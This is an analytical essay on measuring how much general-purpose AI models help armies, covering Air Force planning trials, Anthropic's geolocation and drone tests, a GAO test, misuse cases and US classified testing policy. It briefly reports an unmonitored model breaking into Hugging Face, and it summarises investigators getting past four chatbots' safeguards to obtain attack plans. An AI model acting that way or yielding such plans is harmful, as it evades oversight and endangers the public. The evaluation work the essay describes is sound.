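The company may still forbid the use. Anthropic's usage policy, for instance, has banned battlefield management for ordinary customers since November. Anthropic could close the account if it detected the planning, but the policy would not require anyone to find out how much the model had helped.

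### Whether the gap is deliberate or harmless

Companies and legislators can reply, with good evidence, that they left conventional capability out on purpose. Anthropic says its policy is not meant to be comprehensive, and that its usage policy and research on social effects deal with other concerns. Meta leaves harms that don't meet its criteria to other internal processes. European legislators excluded military AI because national security is the responsibility of the member states and because they thought weapons were better regulated under international law.

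Each of these decisions makes sense on its own, but in most of them the decision-maker assumes that someone else is responsible. The European Union leaves military AI to its member states, whose legal reviews cover the weapons they acquire. The companies leave conventional weapons to their usage policies. When every party deliberately leaves a subject to another, it can go uncovered without anyone intending that.

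The claim that the gap is harmless is harder to dismiss. Well-trained armies could plan operations long before language models existed. Many foreign users are allies, so their gains are welcome, and a brigade that loses access to one model can often switch to another. No one measures the uplift that armies get from other general-purpose software, such as spreadsheets. An exhaustive military assessment of every model would also take specialists away from work on biological and cyber risks, which may well be more dangerous.

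These points apply better to rich armies and ordinary models than to a small state that has weapons but few trained planners, or to the first model that is much better than anything else on sale. Pointing to substitutes is also only a partial answer. For the threats that its policy does cover, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a serious risk even when its own models add little to what competitors already offer. The same openness would be useful for conventional capability, but someone would first have to assess the risk.

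US regulation of commercial imaging satellites is also a precedent for judging how much a commercial product adds. Under rules from 2020, the government sorts these satellites into tiers, partly by whether comparable images are already available from foreign or other American sources. Systems with new capabilities can face tighter conditions. Officials therefore make a judgment much like OpenAI's net-new test for a product that farmers, insurers and armies all buy.

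Developers could test battle planning in stages, as Meta does for cyber capabilities. Meta begins with simple challenges and moves to realistic attacks only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time when it has ten attempts at each task in a category. For battle planning, a developer could begin with a few short exercises marked by retired officers, then run a proper trial if the model did well. The first stage would miss some things, and its pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary. But the developer would have some evidence instead of just assuming the model is harmless, at a small fraction of the cost of a full assessment.

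### What the documents do not reveal

Comparing published rules shows what developers and states have promised or must do, but not whether they do more. Anthropic, for example, tested its models on targeting and weapons engineering although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. Other companies may have run similar tests and kept the results private. Anthropic may also omit material from its public risk reports to comply with export controls or national security restrictions, although it promises to note each omission. Meta says that assessing certain catastrophic risks will necessarily involve government officials, whose role may never become public.

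Companies can also do less than their policies lead readers to expect. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic admitted smaller lapses in a 2024 review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that neither lapse had made its models much less safe. Both concerned capabilities already on its list, so employees and outsiders knew what to check. When a capability is not on any list, a company has made no commitment to test for it or to report a weak or missing test.

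## What open tests of military uplift have measured

Anthropic and two US government bodies have published tests relevant to conventional military capability. A full test of uplift would compare how well the same people do the same military task with a general-purpose model and with the best alternative. None of the published tests does this, but each measures part of it.

### Battle planning against the clock

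Among tests involving people, the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments have come closest to measuring military uplift. In the first round, which began in April 2025, military operators and software developers spent two weeks building small programs to speed up decisions in battle, according to *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*, published by CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that in the second round, that summer, the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. A Royal Australian Air Force summary with the same title describes the machines' recommendations as about as accurate as people's.

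*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes the third round, held in September 2025, in which seven software teams, six from companies and one from the Air Force, worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The task was to propose courses of action (sequences of steps that carry out a commander's intent) for problems such as moving aircraft to a new base. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

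These figures compare software with people, but uplift is the difference in performance between people who have the software and people who don't. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Staff who correct such a draft might do better than either the software or the staff alone, but they might also approve its mistakes because they are in a hurry. The published results don't include a score for staff and software working together.

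The human score was also low partly by design. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that he gave the operators problems outside their normal training, and an hour to solve them under stress. Most of them knew air operations but had to plan for sea, space and cyberspace as well. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators in the third round also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they know, although the host unit's commander says in an article from the U.S. Department of War that the unit's tests resemble real battle management.

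The software had not seen the problems before either. However, the company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and reworded the written guidance in the briefing package so that its program could process them, while the operators had to read the same package of about 20 pages. Some of the gap between 48% and 97% therefore reflects the company's preparation. Accuracy was about equal in the second round, which also suggests that the result depends heavily on the scenario, although the tools may have improved since then.

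Picking out the best tool inflates the machines' score a little further. Suppose six tools each produced 20 plans, and each had a true success rate of 80%. The luckiest of the six would score about 91% on average. That much luck cannot explain a gap of 49 points, but a buyer should not expect 97% from the same tool next time. Henley does not say how many operators or plans there were, or define "viable", so outsiders cannot work out a margin of error. The reported times are also inconsistent, because going from 19 minutes to less than one is a cut of about 95% or more, but the Air Force puts the gain at "up to 90%".

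Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. If every step took 19 minutes, doing this one in a minute would shorten the whole process by 7%. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force did not name the companies, so evaluators can't tell from DASH how much a particular commercial model would help with a foreign army's staff work.

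### Finding people and steering drones

Anthropic's tests of September 2026 have the opposite weakness, because Anthropic named the models but involved hardly any people. In one test, models had to identify a photo's location from the image alone. Across 6,000 photos, Anthropic found a median error of 37 km for its Mythos Preview model and 181 km for Opus 5. For a human comparison, the company used published scores from competitive players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street-level images. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km.

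That comparison is loose because the players could look around and move within each scene, while the models saw a single still picture, often of somewhere other than a street. Neither worked like an intelligence analyst, who could use the image searches and other tools that the test barred. The models showed great skill at one part of an analyst's job, but the test did not measure how much an intelligence unit would gain from using them.

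In another test, models had to identify which accounts in 200 sets of invented social media posts belonged to the same person. A typical set had about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates a person would need two and a half hours to read. Mythos Preview finished its analysis in about 11 minutes. No analyst did the task for comparison, so the result is evidence about speed but doesn't show whether the model's answers were better or worse than a person's.

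In a test of weapons engineering, models wrote flight software for a simulated drone and revised it after each attempt. When the target was a parked vehicle that stood out from its surroundings, Opus 5 hit it on 80% of launches. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, hit it on 15%. Across all nine settings, which included camouflaged and evasive vehicles, the hit rates were 20% for Opus 5 and 1.6% for Kimi K3.

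No human engineer attempted these tasks either. The models had no internet access and no ready-made solutions, so Anthropic reasonably treats the scores as a minimum for what a person could achieve with a model's help. But someone with internet access might find working guidance software without a model, which would make the uplift smaller. Anthropic acknowledges that "we do not measure uplift directly" and that a simulation is no substitute for testing hardware.

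The results are more useful for the narrower question of what a company's model adds for somebody who could download a free one, and the answer depends on the task. In a test of locating people from a week of their posts, the median error was 20 km for Mythos Preview and 26 km for the free Kimi K3. Withholding Mythos Preview would therefore deny a rival very little at this task, but a good deal in drone software. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, since it sells closed models and used the same article to argue for protecting democracies' lead in chips. Other testers could check the Kimi results, because the model's weights are public.

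Opus 5 also beat both Mythos models at hitting vehicles, although Mythos-class models are Anthropic's most capable overall. An official who tested only the model with the highest general scores would have missed the one that wrote the best strike software.

### A covert test by Congress's auditors

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, found that all four produced feasible information for planning an attack. The investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and ran each test once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Every chatbot's safeguards reacted, but the investigators got around them with common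 techniques. They checked the answers through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad.

GAO says that the information was not new, but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The investigators measured how long the chatbots took, which was less than 12 hours each. The "weeks or months" appear to be an estimate, because GAO's summary doesn't mention a team that planned the same attacks without AI. If such a team had needed three days, the chatbots would have saved far less time than GAO's comparison implies.

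Random assignment only decided which chatbot received which scenario, so it did not create a fair comparison between two groups. With one run each, the test cannot rank the chatbots or show how reliably they would succeed again. Even if one treats the four runs as repeats of a single experiment, four successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as 47%, at the 95% confidence level. GAO adds that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Professional investigators may be better than a novice at getting past safeguards and noticing when a plan is wrong.

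The test is stronger evidence about safeguards than about uplift. It showed that the protections on four leading products could fail against a determined user, even one without special access to the models. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, so a repeat of the test might give different results. The scenarios also concerned terrorism. An army already has planners and explosives, so it might gain much less from the same chatbots, or benefit in other tasks.

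### Weapons projects that used a commercial model

Developers also have evidence from real users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, counts six conventional-weapons cases among those Anthropic disclosed in September: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. She notes that the users had AI do work that would otherwise have needed software engineers. In one Chinese case, a user built a suite of about 16 programs for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, went through 12 versions, and at one point set the default scenario to targets in Taiwan.

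Anthropic defines uplift in that report as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it. This is the right comparison, but the company can observe only what happened with AI. The report gives some of the weapons projects a technology readiness level, a standard rating of how close a system is to working in practice. This rating doesn't measure how far the same engineers would have got with another model or a few more months.

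The Yemeni case shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. Users in Houthi-held territory tried to develop advanced missiles with an AI model. They did not field a working device, and their test of a guided rocket failed, according to SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI, Anthropic Says* (2026). The model may have given them no military capability, or it may have helped them reach a test they would not have reached otherwise, in which case the next rocket may work.

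### Small models already in use

In one of the Russian cases, a small freelance team used Claude to write software for armed drones, but trained its own vision model on footage of the war in Ukraine to recognise targets. The team also tested parts of the system on real hardware. Anthropic's simulated strike test did not measure this combination of Claude's software and a separate vision model, because the models in the test all wrote their own detection code by hand instead of training a vision model or using an existing one.

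Small vision models have military uses beyond this case. The Ukrainian models that Gupta and Reddie describe have only millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and run on a computing module about one-fourteenth as powerful as one of Nvidia's data centre chips. Gupta and Reddie also cite *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Gospel and Lavender, targeting systems that Israel has used in Gaza, neither of which is a general-purpose model.

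This evidence is about use and does not measure how much the models help. An army at war has good reason to drop equipment that does not work, so Ukraine's large-scale deployment suggests that the small models help, but it does not show how many more targets the drones hit because of them. The destroyer dataset is weaker evidence still, because it shows what somebody wanted to train without showing whether any weapon uses the result.

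An evaluator who looks only at the largest models would miss smaller systems that already help armies find targets. Rules based on training compute don't cover these systems either, because they fall far below the thresholds. The evaluator could also overestimate a large model's uplift by leaving small models out of the baseline. A large model might still provide some uplift by helping people without the necessary engineers build a small one.

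Gupta and Reddie want regulators to rely on live benchmarks that change as capabilities do and cover data and algorithms as well as compute. A company that sells a chatbot would struggle to run such tests alone, since it has no particular reason to know which small models a foreign army has. A defence ministry could learn this by taking apart a captured drone.

### Who ran the tests and who else could have

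| Test | Who ran it | Comparison without AI | Who else could have run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH battle planning | US Air Force, with software companies | Military operators, number not given | A developer with retired officers and invented data |
| Locating people | Anthropic | GeoGuessr players for photos, none for the other tasks | A ministry, with its own analysts as the comparison |
| Simulated drone software | Anthropic | None | A ministry, which could also fly the software on a test range |
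| Attack planning with chatbots | GAO | None described | Any developer, or an outside institute |
| Weapons projects by real users | Anthropic | None, only the company's own judgment | Only a company that can see its users' activity |

Most of these tests did not depend on knowledge that only developers or only states have. DASH avoided secret data so that civilian companies could take part. Anthropic's drone tests needed a simulator and computing time, which the Air Force could easily afford. Each organisation's tests seem to reflect what it wanted to find out. The Air Force was looking for useful tools, which Ohlund's own team is responsible for developing, so it had little reason to look for harm. Anthropic wanted to know what its customers might misuse. GAO had no product to promote, but it was answering a senator's request about malicious use and did not measure how much attackers gain.

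The two sides used different methods. Anthropic ran each model through 540 simulated launches, under conditions it could repeat exactly, and reported the settings in which its models failed. The Air Force had serving operators from three countries working under realistic pressure, which a company would find hard to supply. GAO, though part of the state, lacked the expertise to judge whether the chatbots' answers would work and had to consult outside specialists.

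A better trial would combine these strengths at modest cost. Forty staff officers could each plan two comparable operations, one with a commercial model and one with their usual software, in random order. Experienced planners would grade the plans without knowing which ones were made with the model. Either a developer or a ministry could organise the trial. A ministry could recruit the officers more easily, while a developer could include an unreleased model.

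Published tests are a poor guide to how much states know, because ministries keep their most sensitive tests secret. Even the Air Force's published figures don't show how its crews perform with and without AI on the classified networks they would use in a war, which is the comparison that would matter most to an adversary.

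## What classified information adds to an assessment

A model's military uplift depends on what its user could already do without it, and some of that information is classified. Two assessors can therefore agree on how well a model does a military task but disagree about its uplift because only one of them has that information. The US government and AI developers have tried several ways of combining it with what developers know about their own models, and those arrangements changed considerably in 2026.

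### One test, several results

Suppose a staff has to plan the resupply of a brigade. This takes 10 hours without software, 6 with the best public tools, and 3 with a new commercial model. One army also has a secret planning system that does it in 2.5 hours. The plans are equally good in every case, so only the time matters.

| User | Best alternative | Time the model saves | Estimate by a developer who knows only the public tools |
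|---|---|---|---|
| Armed group that cannot get planning software | Unaided staff, 10 hours | 7 hours (70%) | 3 hours (50%) |
| Army with public tools | 6 hours | 3 hours (50%) | 3 hours (50%) |
| Army with the secret system | 2.5 hours | None; the model is half an hour slower | 3 hours (50%) |

If officials call any saving of half or more "large", the same test shows a large uplift for the first two users and none for the third. The developer could correct the first row without classified information by finding out what the armed group lacks, but it could not correct the third because it does not know that the system exists.

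Classified information can also make a result more alarming. If the 2.5-hour system belongs to the United States and a rival has only public tools, American staffs are 3.5 hours faster. If the rival then gets the model, that lead shrinks to half an hour. An official with access to both figures could report that the model adds nothing to American forces but would remove six-sevenths of their lead. The developer would see that the rival gains three hours, but not how much of the American lead that removes.

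Secret tools are not always better than public ones. In NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026, the White House told agencies to close the gap between the AI models available to the public and those available to their own staff. An officer on a secure network with no planning software would start from a baseline of 10 hours, so the model would save that officer more time than it would save a civilian.

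An open test with the right control group correctly measures uplift for users who have only public tools. Classified baselines matter mainly when the user is a state or a group that a state has equipped.

### What a developer without clearance cannot know

Even an accurate figure for time saved may be a poor guide to military capability if something else limits what the user can do. Suppose a rival brigade needs 8 hours to bring up fuel and ammunition, and can do this while its staff plans. Cutting the planning from 6 hours to 3 does not let the brigade attack any earlier. If resupply took only 2 hours, the same cut would let it attack 3 hours earlier. An intelligence service may know how long resupply takes from intercepted messages or from watching exercises, while a developer would have to guess.

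Developers also cannot see the secret capabilities that armies already have, including those of their own government. A security clearance only partly solves this, because it does not give access to every secret programme. A cleared officer who tests the model may not know about the 2.5-hour system, and would then report the same three hours as the developer.

Some of the correct answers to test questions are secret. If a model identifies the weak point of an enemy radar, the developer can see that the answer is detailed and confidently worded, but only someone with access to the relevant intelligence can tell whether it is right. A wrong answer could send aircraft to where the radar's coverage is best, which would be negative uplift. The questions can be sensitive too, because they show what worries officials. Officials may therefore be unable to share even the questions with the developer,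 let alone the answers.

Advanced models make it harder to tell what is still secret. In a national security memorandum, the Biden White House (2024) noted that AI had already drawn previously inaccessible insights from redacted and anonymised data, and told defence and intelligence agencies to consider this when deciding what to declassify. A model might therefore combine documents that officials had released separately and reveal a secret that nobody put in its training data.

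### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

US law treats information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it exists, whereas most other government information becomes classified only when an official decides that it should. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, along with some information about nuclear materials, unless the government has removed it from that category. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the definition contains no exception for private people who work something out for themselves.

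In the best-known attempt to enforce the rule against a publisher, the government sued *The Progressive* in 1979 to stop the magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The article drew on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for several months, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material. The courts therefore never settled whether the rule can constitutionally apply to ideas people develop without access to government secrets.

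A developer's employee who asks a model for a nuclear weapon design, to see how dangerous the model is, might cause it to produce Restricted Data on the company's servers. The employee could not tell whether it had, because only someone who knows the real designs could check the answer. Testing without official help is therefore both legally risky and unreliable. The rule on Restricted Data does not extend to battle planning or drones, where a developer can test much more freely and the main obstacle is the missing baseline.

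### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

The Biden memorandum, known as NSM-25, divided the testing of advanced models between open and secret institutions. The AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, was to lead voluntary unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for risks from models acting on their own. The memorandum assigned tests for nuclear risks to the Energy Department, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) builds and maintains the country's warheads.

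The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of how far AI could "accelerate offensive cyber operations". These tests concern uplift, because acceleration can only be measured against what attackers already do. The NNSA was to build facilities that could test models using Restricted Data and secret information about threats. It had to finish its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving the model, and to test modified versions where appropriate, since extra training could bring out abilities that are not apparent in the public version.

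For chemical and biological weapons, agencies first had to write a plan for classified tests, with safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for an offensive weapons programme. Any state that assesses uplift runs this risk, because a laboratory that checks whether a model's recipe works does much the same work as one that plans to use the recipe.

Agencies had to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules, and the institute would tell the developer about any serious danger. A company could learn this way from a secret test it had not run. But the memorandum did not order tests of how much a model would add to a foreign army's targeting or planning.

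NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The new one is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and spies quickly. Its public text does not repeat the NNSA's testing duties or the 30-day rule for sharing results, but the memorandum also called for a classified annex, which may cover some of this. Agencies can continue such tests without a presidential order, but outsiders can no longer point to a published duty to do so.

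A new instruction could improve classified baselines by requiring intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including how other countries use it. Without that information, American officials could fully understand their own 2.5-hour system but not know whether a rival has one.

### The nuclear classifier

The NNSA and Anthropic have worked together since April 2024, and their project is the clearest public example of a company using knowledge it was not allowed to see in full. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says that nuclear risks are hard for a private company to evaluate alone because nuclear information is so sensitive. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine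 or policy, and kept its classification low enough to share with Anthropic.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically. The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic revised it in response.

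When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts in a test, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, 0.052 × *h* = 0.038, where *h* is the harmful share of the test, so *h* is about 73%. Only about 80 of the roughly 300 prompts were therefore harmless. With no false alarms on 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, at the 95% confidence level.

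Harmful prompts are also much rarer in real traffic than in a test where they make up three-quarters of the prompts. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for every dangerous conversation. Anthropic found false alarms after it began running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, for instance when news from the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second program, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

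The project shows that an agency can turn secret knowledge into something a company can use without giving the company the secrets. Anthropic thinks the approach could work in other areas of national security. However, the project did not measure uplift. A classifier can spot a dangerous question without anyone knowing how much the answer would help.

A list of warning signs would probably work less well for conventional warfare. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for certain details of a warhead, so a list of those questions can be fairly short and stay valid for years. But historians, wargamers and officers of friendly armies all have innocent reasons to ask how to move a brigade across a river. For battle planning, a ministry would help more by sharing a realistic exercise and a way of marking it.

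### The executive order of June 2026

Three days before NSPM-11, the White House issued Executive Order 14409. Its section on advanced models provides for a secret test, an official label and an offer of early access.

The test is a classified benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It makes sense to keep such tasks secret because developers could train their models on published ones, deliberately or by accident, and raise the scores without improving the underlying ability. Realistic tasks might also reveal weaknesses in government networks.

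The Director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order doesn't specify a user or a baseline, so the threshold may be based on a model's ability rather than its gain over existing tools. In that case, a model could qualify even if several others were just as good.

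The early access lasts up to 30 days, before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, such as operators of power grids or banks. The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that defenders can find and fix weaknesses before the model spreads. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

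Critics doubt that the scheme is as voluntary as it sounds. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote on X that the NSA applies the label "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Only the next step, handing over the model, is optional. His point is strongest for models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. The NSA can hardly test an unreleased model that its developer hasn't shared, and early access was meant for those models.

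Companies that refuse to take part could still be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or a place among the trusted partners, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note from the law firm Skadden. They advise developers to plan for staff with security clearances. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. It also says that foreign companies may face objections from their own governments if they submit a model to an American intelligence agency.

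### How officials have carried it out

A White House official said the framework for access was complete by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House kept the framework private even though only the benchmark tasks and thresholds are classified, as Constantin points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

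On 4 August, White House staff went through the AI model evaluation framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that uninvited companies did not know what the framework contained, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. An ally might therefore receive neither the model nor the test result, even if the capability mattered just as much to its own defence.

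The White House also told developers in August that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. It did so on the same day that the National Cyber Director was promoting American open-source AI abroad, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because a month's warning is most useful for a model that nobody can withdraw later.

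Late that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that he did not say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased model, and that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. Companies cooperated in other ways. OpenAI worked with the government before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a cyber model the same month, according to Forlini. Neither case shows what the NSA's benchmark measured or whether its scores affected any decisions.

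Meanwhile, civilian testing became less visible. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. In June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked officials to let CAISI publish where possible. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) supports a role for the NSA but argues that open results help other researchers, and cites CAISI's published work on security flaws in Chinese models.

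### A baseline dispute that outsiders cannot settle

A disagreement about Anthropic's Mythos model shows the problem with tests that only one side can see. In June, Senator Mark Warner, citing NSA head General Joshua Rudd, told a hearing that the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that an official separately confirmed that the model had found weaknesses. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists, who wanted the government to lift an export order on Anthropic's models, wrote that Mythos was "quite good" at such work but "not uniquely good".

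Both statements could be true. Warner did not say who would have needed weeks, but he was presumably thinking of human experts or older tools. The specialists compared Mythos with other current models, many of which they use themselves. In the planning example, his baseline would be 10 hours and theirs would be close to 3. The NSA could settle most of this by running a competitor's model against the same systems and publishing only how the two results compared, but it has not said whether it has done so.

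The NSA also has an interest in the answer. According to *New York Times* reporting cited by Defense One, it has been using a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This gives the agency first-hand knowledge of what the model adds, which few others have, but it also means the agency uses the capability it is supposed to judge. Officials who rely on a model may be slow to call it too dangerous, or may be quick to do so to keep others from having it.

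### What the state may not know about the model

A classified baseline helps only if testers also measure the model's performance accurately. Suppose intelligence shows that a rival's staff needs 5 hours for the planning task. The model can do it in 3, but only with the right instructions and supporting software. Government testers who lack these might take 5 hours with the model and wrongly conclude that it saves no time.

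- The true uplift is 5 − 3 = 2 hours.
- The developer, which uses the public baseline, finds 6 − 3 = 3 hours.
- The ministry, which gets less out of the model, finds 5 − 5 = 0 hours.

Here the ministry makes the larger error, even though it has better intelligence. Its result is also more dangerous, because people could conclude from it that nobody needs to act.

What testers can learn depends on the kind of access they have. Defense One notes that the NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy inside a government system, or receive it for testing classified networks. Testers with an ordinary account may learn mostly what the model refuses to do. To learn what it could do for someone who had removed its safeguards, they need a version without those safeguards or the ability to retrain the model, as NSM-25 envisaged for tests of nuclear risk.

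The Congressional Research Service warns that the 30-day review may be too short to identify some risks. Thirty days is enough to run an automated benchmark. It could also be enough for a small trial with officers, but only if the participants, exercises and graders are ready before the model arrives. The first of the Air Force's DASH experiments took two weeks. Companies that take part may have to answer detailed questions about a model's design and training data. Their answers would help the testers, but would also put valuable commercial secrets into government files that foreign spies would want to obtain.

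Skilled staff are scarce as well. The people who can get the most out of a model often work for the company that built it, at salaries that a government struggles to match. NSM-25 acknowledged a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent within Government" and called for faster clearances. NSPM-11 addresses the same problem with special pay and a reserve of outside experts whom agencies can call on. The Congressional Research Service adds that the June order relies on existing budgets and leaves it unclear what resources the benchmark will get.

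### Telling a developer the result

After comparing a model with a secret system, a ministry could tell the developer only whether the uplift is "some" or "none". But the developer could still learn something about how fast the secret system is. If the developer's model does a task in 3 hours and the ministry reports no uplift, the developer can infer that the secret system takes 3 hours or less. If next year's model takes 2 hours and the answer changes to "some", the developer can work out that the secret system takes between 2 and 3 hours.

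A ministry can reveal less classified information by sending the developer a decision instead of a measurement. An order not to sell the model to certain countries could reflect a large uplift, a diplomatic promise or a shortage of other evidence, so it reveals little about any secret system. But the developer then can't learn from the result or notice a mistake. A middle course is to give clearances to a few of the developer's employees. They could check how the ministry used the model, but they would have to ask their colleagues to act on a conclusion without explaining it.

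### Cleared outside evaluators

Evaluators from outside both the developer and the deciding agency could catch errors that secrecy would otherwise hide. Mingyan Liu's essay *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with nobody qualified to correct it. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These centres depend on government money, but contractors run them. Liu suggests MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and three others that already do cyber and AI work for the agencies concerned.

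The centres have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict work for other clients, so they do not need money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, the programme under which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. Liu accepts that another step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have government contracts.

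The proposal deals better with pressure from companies than from the state. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes the centres' long-term relationships with the agencies that support them, which are supposed to make their advice well informed and objective. But a centre that depends on defence contracts may hesitate to say that a model the Pentagon favours is too dangerous to export, or that one the Pentagon fears adds no military capability. Congress could reduce this risk by having the centres send their findings to its intelligence committees as well as to the NSA.

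Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, to publish criteria for trusted partners. This would reveal little secret information, since a power station operator can learn how to qualify without seeing the benchmark. But the published criteria would not help anyone check the benchmark itself.

An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a new centre of this kind for the Commerce Department. The centre would evaluate models and develop benchmarks, and unlike an ordinary government office, it could compete with industry for staff. Creating a new centre would do more to address the staff shortage, but using existing centres would be faster.

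Neither plan would by itself extend testing to conventional warfare, because Liu's assessors would work on the cyber benchmark and the laboratory's remit is general. For the planning task, a cleared evaluator would need the model and advice on using it from the developer, and the 2.5-hour figure from the ministry. The evaluator would also need an instruction to compare the model's performance with that figure, and no published US rule requires anyone to give one.

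## How exporters classify their own products under ITAR and EAR

American export law already divides a similar judgment between companies and the state. A company that wants to sell a product abroad decides for itself which rules cover the product, which lawyers call self-classification. Officials can answer the company's questions in advance, overrule it later and punish it for mistakes. Auditors have examined the system for decades, so some of its failures are well known.

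### From the Munitions List to EAR99

An exporter starts with the US Munitions List, the catalogue of military items that ITAR covers. Under *22 CFR Part 120*, the State Department's definitions and procedures for ITAR, the exporter uses the item's general characteristics to find the likely category, then tries to match the item to an entry. Some entries name specific items, while others are catch-alls for anything "specially designed" for a listed item, such as the unnamed parts of a missile. An entry that names the item takes precedence over a catch-all. Anything on the list is a "defense article", and the exporter needs the State Department's approval to send it abroad unless an exemption applies.

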